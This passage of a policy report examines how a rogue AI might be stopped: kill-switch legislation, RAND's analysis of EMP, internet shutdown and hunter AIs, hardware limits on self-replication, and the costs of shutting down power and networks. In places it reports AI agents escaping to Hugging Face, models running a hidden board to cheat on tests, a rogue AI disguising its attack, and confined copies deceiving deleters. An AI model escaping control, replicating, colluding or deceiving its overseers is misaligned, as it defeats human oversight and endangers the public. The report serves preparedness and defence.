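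The other problem is the revenue threshold. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, so it would probably miss the mid-sized firm in the Brown scenario. It would cover the original developer, but that company cannot stop the agent. The bill also gives officials no power over the owner of the building or the electric utility. The secretary could widen the definitions by regulation, but would have to do so before the emergency. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals generally concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

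Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, he will have to reintroduce it. Some opponents think the bill would make matters worse, as the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. Hackers could target a compulsory switch, and one that worked on every large model would be especially attractive to them.

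California has no comparable power, because Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Those reports could alert officials to a dangerous system, but the law does not specify who may switch it off.

The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure, though this duty will not apply before December 2027. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. These powers are useful against a company with an address and customers in Europe, but they were designed to regulate a market and are less suited to an emergency that may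 be over in an hour.

Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve and when the system may resume. He also had two language models classify more than 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. When an AI agent could have been stopped but wasn't, the missing element was mostly technical. This qualifies the Brown paper, which describes mainly legal obstacles. Better laws would help most where responders already have a practical way to stop the system.

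### Why Britain refused

The British proposal came closest to giving the government direct power over data centres. An amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would have allowed ministers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in a security or operational emergency. His own party's government rejected it in September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*).

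According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, the government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or was developed abroad. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch to stop a model used worldwide, but a much weaker one against having a switch at all. If a rogue AI were attacking hospitals from a data centre near London, the power to close that data centre would be useful whatever was happening in other countries.

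On 30 November, less than three months after the refusal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He called for countries to unite behind that principle. International agreement would address the government's objection, but ministers would still need legal authority to act inside Britain.

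### The cost of using the switch

Vermeer's doubt about incentives applies to several companies. The developer would lose revenue if it shut the system down, and perhaps lose customers to its rivals. A data-centre owner would risk lawsuits from tenants, and a utility could be blamed for a blackout. Each has a reason to wait for someone else to act, especially while the evidence is unclear.

The penalties in the AI Kill Switch Act would give smaller companies a stronger reason to comply than larger ones. A company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is almost 15 times the daily AI revenue of a company that only just meets the Act's threshold of $500 million a year. For a company earning $50 billion a year from AI, it is about 15 percent of a day's revenue, and management might prefer to pay while it fought the order in court. A fine based on a share of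 revenue would avoid this difference.

Pressure to keep a system running can also come from inside a company. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* draws a lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The comparison is imperfect, because employees might be glad to see a rogue AI shut down, but it is closer for a popular and profitable system that has so far given only ambiguous signs of danger.

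Anthropic's obedience in June 2026 is evidence on the other side, as is OpenAI's decision that month to delay the release of GPT-5.6 after a government request. Companies can evidently accept the losses from stopping when the authorities insist, though they may be slower to stop when the decision is theirs alone.

### What would make the easy case work

Responders first need to know where models run. A public authority could keep a confidential register of the data centres that host the most capable systems and the people who can shut down each one. The register would also have to include modified versions run by other firms, or it would omit the agent in the Brown scenario. Cloud companies and colocation owners already know who rents their machines, but not always what those customers run on them.

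The government should have the legal power to give a stop order to whoever can act fastest, often the operator of the building. Perez recommends emergency authority to order a stop at the level of infrastructure, and a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every site where that is possible. Legislators could also protect operators from lawsuits when they obey an order in good faith, and let a judge review the order afterwards, so that there is still a check on the government but no one has to wait for a hearing.

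Developers can gain time to cut off a system by limiting how fast data leaves the data centre. Copying out a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, compared with 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Text needs little bandwidth, so such a limit might be practical for a system that only writes and answers questions. It would do less to contain an agent that could cause harm with a few short commands.

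People also have to practise shutting a system down. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that passengers walked by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though anyone was allowed to. The man died ten days later. A data-centre technician faces a harder decision, because pressing the wrong button could cut off a hospital's records.

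A realistic exercise would begin with an ambiguous alarm and end with the chosen racks switched off. The team would disconnect the network first, so that the AI couldn't copy itself elsewhere, and then cut the mains, battery and generator power while preserving the evidence. The team would also have to reach the right people at three in the morning without their usual messaging system, which a rogue AI might be reading.

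## Whether a system that had spread worldwide could be stopped

Cutting the power to a few racks stops a system only if no copy of it is running elsewhere. The hardest case is a rogue AI that already runs in many countries, partly on machines that nobody has identified. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study of this case published in November 2025, considers three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to attack the rogue one. It concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable.

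### An opponent that needs no people

Vermeer's scenario begins late in the crisis. The system has spread around the world or soon will, and officials have established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. They do not have to detect the system or prove what it is, tasks that might take up most of the available time in a real emergency.

He also imagines a very strong opponent that has access to important physical systems and can keep running without human maintainers. No such system exists yet, as Cotra and Lee agree, so a rogue AI that spread today would gradually lose machines as their parts failed.

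Vermeer chose measures that could reach the whole world without long negotiations. This ruled out cutting the power to particular data centres, isolating parts of a network, and trying to deter or persuade the system. He also left out microwave weapons and strikes on power stations, because he doubted that anyone could use them globally. He thinks the local and non-technical measures are probably essential to a full strategy. He is therefore pessimistic about three drastic measures used by one country, and many countries acting together might do better.

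### A nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. A wire one centimetre long would then pick up about 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it, and longer wires would pick up more.

An electromagnetic pulse is a poor weapon against a data centre, because long wires pick up the most energy from it and the longest belong to the power grid. The chips sit inside buildings that block part of the pulse. Vermeer notes that metal walls without windows would cut the strength of the pulse indoors to a tenth. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help them survive. Without a test using a real pulse, nobody can be sure how much equipment would fail.

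Covering enough area would also be difficult. The pulse from one explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but it would be close to full strength over only about 100,000. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take about 150 explosions, spaced out to give the atmosphere time to recover after each one. Vermeer offers this figure as an extreme example, and far fewer weapons would be enough if the only targets were known data centres. However, officials could cut the electricity to those data centres instead.

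An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would do enormous harm to the people it was meant to protect. Engineers can reconnect the supply after an ordinary power shutdown, but a pulse could break equipment that they would first have to replace. If the rogue AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover while people were still without power and telephones. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

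The plan would make sense only if the pulses did enough damage, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the AI suffered more than humanity, and no other country responded with a massive nuclear attack. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold.

### Cutting the internet

The purpose of a network shutdown would be to stop the system from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. But the internet has no central switch, because many independent organisations run its parts and engineers designed it to send traffic around failures.

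Officials could try to disrupt the shared systems that direct internet traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all the largest network companies at once to disrupt the routing system, and most of them are probably based abroad. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks like an easier target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in US territory. But most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, because many other computers keep copies of the directory's records. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the directory exists mainly because people find names easier to use.

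Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be more thorough, but Vermeer considers it impossible to do quickly enough to be useful. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Large companies also have private links that bypass the exchange points, and satellites provide further routes. Thousands of people would have to disconnect cables at hundreds of sites, and almost every government would have to agree.

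A partial shutdown of the internet is more realistic than a complete one, because a small number of exchange points carry a large share of the traffic. Gruetzemacher points out that even a partial shutdown can disrupt a rogue AI. Slow connections would delay the copying of large models, but short commands would still reach copies already in place.

If the internet shutdown lasted, people would lose much more than the AI would. Payments, emergency services and the controls of many factories and utilities depend on the internet. Responders depend on it too, and would have to find the remaining copies of the AI without it. Vermeer stresses that even a successful shutdown would contain the system without destroying it.

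### AI that hunts AI

The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other programs, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread to as many computers as possible and use up their processing capacity, leaving the rogue AI less to run on. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

Vermeer considers these programs more promising than a pulse or a network shutdown, and they would do less damage to infrastructure. But they are speculative, and a program able to defeat a rogue AI could be dangerous itself. The hunter might need the same independence that made the rogue AI hard to control, and tight restrictions might make it lose. An off switch would help people clear away the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

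The hunter's makers could give it whole data centres to run in, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing capacity from one device after another. This advantage could make up for the restrictions on the hunter if the extra computing made it sufficiently more capable. Gruetzemacher thinks such programs would be more useful for removing a contained system than for stopping one that is still spreading, because they would not immediately cut off its machines and power.

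Vermeer suggests using hunting programs first, then a network shutdown, and a pulse only as a last resort. But these measures could interfere with each other. The hunting programs need a network to reach infected machines, and a pulse might disable the data centres they run in.

### Many local shutdowns

Because one country is unlikely to succeed alone, Vermeer recommends that governments plan together before a crisis so that they could respond quickly with local, regional and national measures. If enough governments switched off the AI data centres in their own territory, they might achieve much of what a worldwide network or power shutdown was meant to do, while leaving hospitals and water pumps running.

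Countries would need some way of trusting each other, since one that switched off its AI might fear that a rival had not. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, discusses a similar problem in international agreements. It suggests that, as a last resort, countries could power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states check them. This would take time to arrange, so it would help little in an emergency unless governments had already agreed on the procedure.

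Vermeer also concludes that preventing such a crisis is especially important because the remedies are so poor. Soares, who expects a capable system to escape before anyone can unplug it, drew the same lesson from the break-in at Hugging Face. He called it a "warning shot" against making the models smarter and said that heeding it would probably take global collaboration (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*).

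### A cyberattack with no known author

Officials in a real crisis might not know they were fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that explored this problem. RAND ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

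In the first turn, a huge cyberattack struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of power and water systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks abroad. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide, and begun taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals.

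The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

- **China:** They would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** They would build a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI:** They would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

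The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess about who was behind an attack could therefore start a war and give the AI agents more time. A rogue AI that understood this might make its attack look like a government's.

Recent events suggest that the delay in the exercise was realistic. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and it had also failed for weeks to notice that a group of its models had set up a secret internal message board to share ideas for cheating on tests, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

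The players did identify some measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare ways of disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the government had little ability to shut down such machines selectively. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made and operated them, including some abroad. Players in one session added that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise all this.

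They also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could become dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

Many players said that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. Their pessimism partly reflects the script, in which the agents had spread worldwide before anyone could identify them. Smith and colleagues recorded what the players wanted to do but did not test whether it would have worked, so the exercise is better evidence of how confused the first week could be than of whether people could stop the agents.

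### Why containment is not the end

Even if one of these measures stopped or isolated every copy of the rogue AI, its weights would survive on disk, and a person or an automatic process could load them once power and networks returned. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early "essentially resets the clock". People might be worse off in a second shutdown, because they would have used up some of their food, fuel and medicine during the first.

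After an accidental loss of control, disconnecting the agents from each other may be enough to remove the threat. A rogue AI is harder to remove because it may have prepared for containment. A confined copy that is still running may also try to deceive or persuade the people trying to delete it.

A cooperative company might delete every copy of its model and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. Barnett explains that ordinary training creates many copies, because developers spread a model across many chips and save versions as they go. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

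Finding nearly every copy of the system may be enough to contain it, but eliminating it requires finding them all, which becomes harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that searchers have a 99.9 percent chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding every copy is about 90 percent if there are 100, about 37 percent if there are 1,000, and practically zero if there are 10,000.

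Gruetzemacher says one sure method is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely. People might restore electricity but keep computers disconnected from each other, or replace the network and computing equipment before reconnecting anything. He doubts that a society would accept this unless the incident had come close to threatening its existence. A surviving rogue AI would probably stay quiet, so each uneventful week would make the restrictions seem less necessary. That would make it harder to rebuild without restoring the threat.

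### The hardware a strong model needs

Some experts doubt that a powerful AI could spread so widely. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that it was "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself this way, because it needs too many resources. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also reports that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

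Memory limits which computers could run such a system. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. A top gaming graphics card has around 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill more than 30 such cards. A single server with eight large data-centre chips could hold them. Engineers can shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely, but shrinking it too far makes it work less well. An ordinary home computer could store the model on a large disk but could not run it at a useful speed.

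A strong rogue AI would probably run in hundreds or thousands of places with suitable chips, rather than on billions of phones and laptops. Barnett notes that a relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. If governments shut these down together, they could remove most of the system's capacity without cutting off everyone's internet or electricity.

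Shutting down most of the world's AI chips might still leave many copies of a rogue AI running, because each copy needs only a few chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million AI chips and governments switch off 99 percent of them. If the rogue AI controlled the remaining 100,000 and each copy needed eight, it could run 12,500 copies. The shutdown would have slowed the AI enormously but not stopped it. Smuggling makes the remaining chips harder to find, and the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

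Some agents don't need powerful hardware because they send their requests to a model on a company's servers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, points out that such an agent can work from an ordinary laptop with an internet connection. It could spread easily, but it would lose its model if the company cut off access. An agent that carried its own weights would not depend on the company, but it would need much more powerful machines.

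Evidence for the hardware limit goes out of date quickly. In October 2025, Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI described the lack of suitable chips in most computers as "a meaningful constraint for today". Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Smaller models that match older, larger ones are usually cheaper to run as well. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, accepts that the most capable models may need specialised equipment but argues that each generation brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheaper hardware. Researchers writing on the security blog cleverhans have already shown, in an isolated network, that a self-spreading program can rely on an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics chip.

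These demonstrations all took place under laboratory conditions. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that there was still a large gap between them and a system that could reliably keep itself running while people tried to shut it down. AI agents can now work on much longer tasks, so the gap has probably narrowed, but nobody has publicly documented a leading model surviving on its own across the internet.

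Defenders could get more use out of the hardware limit by making chips harder to obtain. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks for customers of cloud companies, online banks and freelance marketplaces, which a rogue AI might use to rent computers or hire people. Such checks would not stop it from hijacking machines, but they would block the easier option of renting them.

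The limit gives less protection against weaker systems. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices, and would be hard to eradicate because they would be everywhere. At present, the models most able to plan a takeover are also the hardest to spread. Each gain in efficiency weakens that protection, because it lets a more capable model run on more common machines.

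## What would stop working if the machines were switched off

The further a rogue AI spreads, the more machines people would have to switch off to stop it, and the more ordinary services they would lose. The number of deaths would depend on what those services need and how long they can keep running without it.

### An AI shutdown

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within an hour and a half, in an accidental and partial AI shutdown. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's first fault lasted about half an hour, while some of Grok's services were down for three and a half hours. Grok's developer confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a common cause. A Slovenian journalist noted with some surprise in Monitor's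 *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that the world did not stop.

An outage of a few hours is a mild test, because most users could put their work off until later. They had also been through outages before. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to that day, averaging about an hour each. A week without any of the large models would be more disruptive, because backlogs would grow within days at companies that had cut the staff who used to do the work. After some weeks, those companies would have to hire and train people again.

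On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every way they use AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The known uses are mostly advisory. Utilities use AI to predict outages and demand, find overgrown trees in drone photographs, inspect equipment and answer customers. Without these tools they would forecast less accurately and send crews to the wrong place more often, but the power would probably stay on. The inventories could still reveal uses more directly involved in controlling equipment.

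Hospitals seem less dependent on AI than their wide use of it suggests. The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a survey of 120 US health systems, in which 75 percent used at least one AI application, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) reports that the most common use of predictive AI was to forecast how inpatients' health would develop, which 92 percent of the hospitals that had it did. Without these forecasts, nurses could still observe patients and use their monitors and charts.

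British finance shows a similar gap between using AI and depending on it. In the latest survey by the central bank and the financial regulator, 86 percent of firms had adopted AI, but they made little use of it for autonomous trading, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, but the count does not show how many of them an agency could do without for a month.

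Software may be where people would miss AI most. Existing programs would keep running without the models that helped to write them, but would be harder to repair. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI tools recently helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP and Java, two very widely used programming languages. If governments switched off the commercial models while criminals kept copies of open-weight ones, attackers would go on finding such flaws quickly, defenders would have to return to slower methods, and the danger would grow each week.

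Officials would also have to decide what counts as AI. The New York order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition would include the fraud filters that banks have used for decades. Switching those off would do a lot of damage without helping to stop a rogue AI, because a fraud filter can only detect fraud.

### A network shutdown

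In the first hours without the internet, waterworks would probably keep pumping while shops struggled to make even small sales.

The waterworks would keep running without the internet because each machine has a small, rugged computer beside it that would stay connected. This computer, called a programmable logic controller, reads the sensors many times a second and opens a valve or slows a motor according to fixed rules. It also reports to a control room, where operators monitor the whole plant and change the settings. Operators of a pipeline or a rural water network could lose contact with their distant sites unless they had private links, and would then have to send people out to them.

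Shops would struggle because a card terminal sends each purchase through the shop's bank and the card network to the customer's bank for approval. Some terminals can store payments and send them later, but the shop or its bank then takes the risk that the customer doesn't have the money. Cash would help until people ran out of it, since cash machines need the network too.

Canadians lost many of these services on 8 July 2022, after engineers at the telephone and internet company Rogers made a mistake while updating its core network. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, many of them for a day or longer. Some could not reach the emergency services, and the debit-card system Interac failed across the country. The consultancy Xona Partners, which reviewed the outage for the regulator, found that the engineers relied on the failed network to reach the equipment. A government that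 cut the internet on purpose could have the same trouble restoring it.

Supply chains would fail more slowly. Many companies keep little stock and rely on frequent deliveries (just-in-time supply). A supermarket's tills record what customers buy, its computers order replacements, and warehouses and hauliers pass the orders along electronically. Lorries already on the road would still arrive on the first day. After a few days, shelves would start to empty even if the warehouses were full, because nobody would know what to send where. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could set off a supply-chain catastrophe, and he names medicines as a priority for preparation.

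On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk and disabled its computers. Russian military hackers had aimed the program at Ukraine. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chairman, later said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. In the meantime they improvised, handling about 80 percent of the usual volume, largely by hand.

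Maersk was also lucky. Andy Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that the company lost almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the computer before the attack. Staff took bookings through WhatsApp and private email accounts, which would not have worked in a network shutdown. Most other shipping companies, banks and suppliers also still had working computers. Maersk's 80 percent is therefore an optimistic guide to what a whole economy could do without the internet.

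Computers can also fail while the network is working. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start properly, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. The airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers who monitored 2,232 US hospitals from outside detected disrupted services at 759 (Tully et al., 2025). Microsoft's estimate amounts to less than one percent of all Windows machines, but the disruption was widespread because companies that run critical services were especially likely to have bought CrowdStrike's software.

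### A power shutdown

Almost every service has some reserve against a power cut, but many replenish that reserve with the help of other services that have also lost power.

| Service | What keeps it going at first | What it needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Batteries at the masts, often for a few hours | Generators, diesel and drivers |
| Road fuel | Fuel already in vehicles | Electric pumps at depots and filling stations |
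| Tap water | Water stored above the level of the taps | Electric pumps and treatment chemicals |
| Chilled food | About 4 hours in a closed fridge, 2 days in a full freezer | Electricity, or fuel for a generator |
| Hospitals | Generators, commonly with fuel for one to several days | Diesel, water, medicines and staff who can get to work |
| Gas-fired power stations | Emergency supplies for a safe stop | Gas, a grid connection and contact with the control room |

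Suppose a water company has a generator at its main pumping station and a contract for diesel. When the tank runs low, the manager has to contact the supplier, but the mobile network is down. Even if the message gets through, the supplier may have plenty of diesel in underground tanks but no electricity to pump it out. If it can fill a tanker, the driver still has to get there without traffic lights. A little backup can prevent a lot of trouble if it is in the right place, such as a generator at the supplier to run its pumps.

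Lancaster, in north-west England, went through the early stages of a similar breakdown after a flood disabled a substation on 5 December 2015. About 61,000 homes and businesses lost electricity, most of them for more than a day. *Living without electricity* (2016), a study for the Royal Academy of Engineering, reports that the city also lost most of its mobile phone coverage, card payments and cash machines, and that battery radios became an important source of news. But engineers brought in dozens of large generators from elsewhere in the country, and people could drive to the next town.

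The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 covered a much larger area. At 12:33 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, which cut off more than 50 million people. European grid operators traced the collapse to voltages that rose too high, which made generators disconnect and pushed the voltage higher still. Trains stopped between stations and petrol pumps failed. Phones worked at first, then lost service as the masts' batteries ran down. Within about five hours, internet traffic had fallen by around 80 percent in Spain and 90 percent in Portugal compared with the week before, according to the internet company Cloudflare. A power shutdown therefore also cuts most people off from the network before the first evening is over.

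Power returned to Spain and Portugal overnight, so the blackout did not show what would have failed next. *What Happens During a Blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011), a study by the German parliament's technology assessment office, examined a long power cut across several German states. It concluded that after a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential supplies, and that medical care would largely break down within about a week. Households would urgently need water sooner than food.

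Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers got their electricity back about 11 months later. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths from all the effects of the storm in roughly the first five months. The great majority of the island's more than three million people survived, but they received fuel, food, generators and repair crews from outside. In a worldwide power shutdown, no unaffected region would be left to send such help.

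### Restarting a dead grid

Switching the electricity back on is much harder than switching it off, because most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans, fuel equipment and control systems before they can generate any. If a neighbouring grid is still working, operators can draw power from it. If not, they have to do a black start, which means restoring the grid from stations that can start without outside power.

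The power stations that can restart without electricity from the grid are often hydroelectric plants, where a battery or a small diesel generator is enough to open the gates and let the water turn the turbine. The operators use the first plant to energise a line to a larger power station, which can then start its own equipment. They also reconnect customers one district at a time. The demand from each new district has to match the available generation closely, or the frequency will move outside its safe range and the generators will disconnect again. This is harder after a long cut, because customers' refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners all start at once and draw more power than usual.

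In this way the operators create several small "islands" of working grid. Before joining two islands, the operators have to match the islands' voltage and frequency and bring their waves into step. They need telephones to organise this, and charged batteries at the substations to move the switches remotely. If the batteries run out before the grid is restarted, crews have to visit the substations.

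After the April 2025 blackout, Spain restored its transmission grid in about 16 hours, using its own hydroelectric plants and help from France and Morocco. Portugal took about 12 hours, relying at first on two power stations, one hydroelectric and one gas-fired. These are excellent results, but the grid's equipment was undamaged, fuel was available and the staff were at work. Britain has set a slower target of restoring 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

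On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, opened the switches at about 30 substations and cut off some 225,000 customers. They also erased software and flooded a call centre with false calls so that customers could not report the cuts. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for months while they repaired the control systems.

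Ukrainian crews restored power manually after a cyberattack, which is the best evidence that manual fallback can work in an electricity grid. But the national grid had kept running, so the crews only had to reconnect their regions to it and did not need a black start (restarting a grid after a total shutdown). Kim Zetter (2016), who reconstructed the attack for Wired, pointed out that many American utilities lacked manual backup controls and might have taken longer to recover.

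### How automation wears away skill

The Ukrainian crews could run their grid by hand because they still knew how. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why successful automation makes operators less likely to keep that skill. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poorly suited to both jobs.

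People find it very hard to keep watching a process when little happens, so an operator may miss the first signs of trouble. Taking over from the machine requires practice, which automation has removed. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators form by making the decisions themselves, so someone who has just been called in has to start from nothing. The operator also needs more skill than before, because the machine handles normal conditions and leaves only the abnormal ones.

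Bainbridge added that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills its operators had learned by operating plants by hand. Later operators would never have had those skills. She concluded that the best automated systems, which rarely fail, may need the greatest investment in training.

A study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) fits her argument. Their clinics had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

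Nobody assigned the patients at random, however, and the doctors were doing many more examinations by the later period. Tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. It would also be surprising if doctors who had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies lost that much skill in three months. They may have become less attentive without the highlighting, and perhaps could recover their attention in a few days.

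Research on pilots suggests that different skills fade at different speeds. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the moving map, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of control rooms, staff might remember how to close a switch but struggle to decide which one to close.

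A randomised trial at Anthropic supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. In a quiz afterwards, those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent and those without one averaged 67 percent. Some participants who asked the assistant to explain things did well, so the loss depended on how they used it. The trial covered only one short session, but it is a better test than the Polish study of whether AI caused the difference. People who never learned a job have no earlier skill to recover through practice, unlike experienced workers who have become rusty.

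### Manual fallback, drills and weaker models

A manual fallback needs equipment that people can work by hand, people who know how to work it, and information they can read without the system that failed. The equipment is the easiest part to inspect, since anyone can see whether a valve has a handwheel. Finding enough people is harder, because one operator in a control room may have replaced dozens who once visited the sites. The operators also need diagrams and telephone numbers on paper, because they may not be able to open the digital copies.

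Drills maintain the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. In November 2018 engineers and security specialists spent a week restarting a small electricity grid on Plum Island, off Long Island, while another team attacked its controls. Simulators are cheaper, but Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can program one with an unforeseen fault. Exercises therefore have to teach operators to diagnose unfamiliar problems as well as to follow the checklist.

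Services can also keep working in a limited way during emergencies. Sweden's central bank has been working with banks and shops so that people can buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a long network failure, with the banks settling the payments later. That would keep shops open in a network shutdown and cost much less than a second network.

Some AI services are too large or too fast for people to take over by hand. A proposal known as "safe fallback" would replace a dangerous model with a weaker one that its operators trust. Suppose an AI company learns that copies of its newest model, which hundreds of firms use to detect intrusions, are secretly preparing an attack. The company would warn the firms and send all their requests to an older model, using instructions already adapted for it. The firms would add human specialists to check the older model's work until the company had dealt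 with the problem. The company and the firms would have planned and tested the switch beforehand, and regulators could require these preparations, just as they require hospitals to have backup generators.

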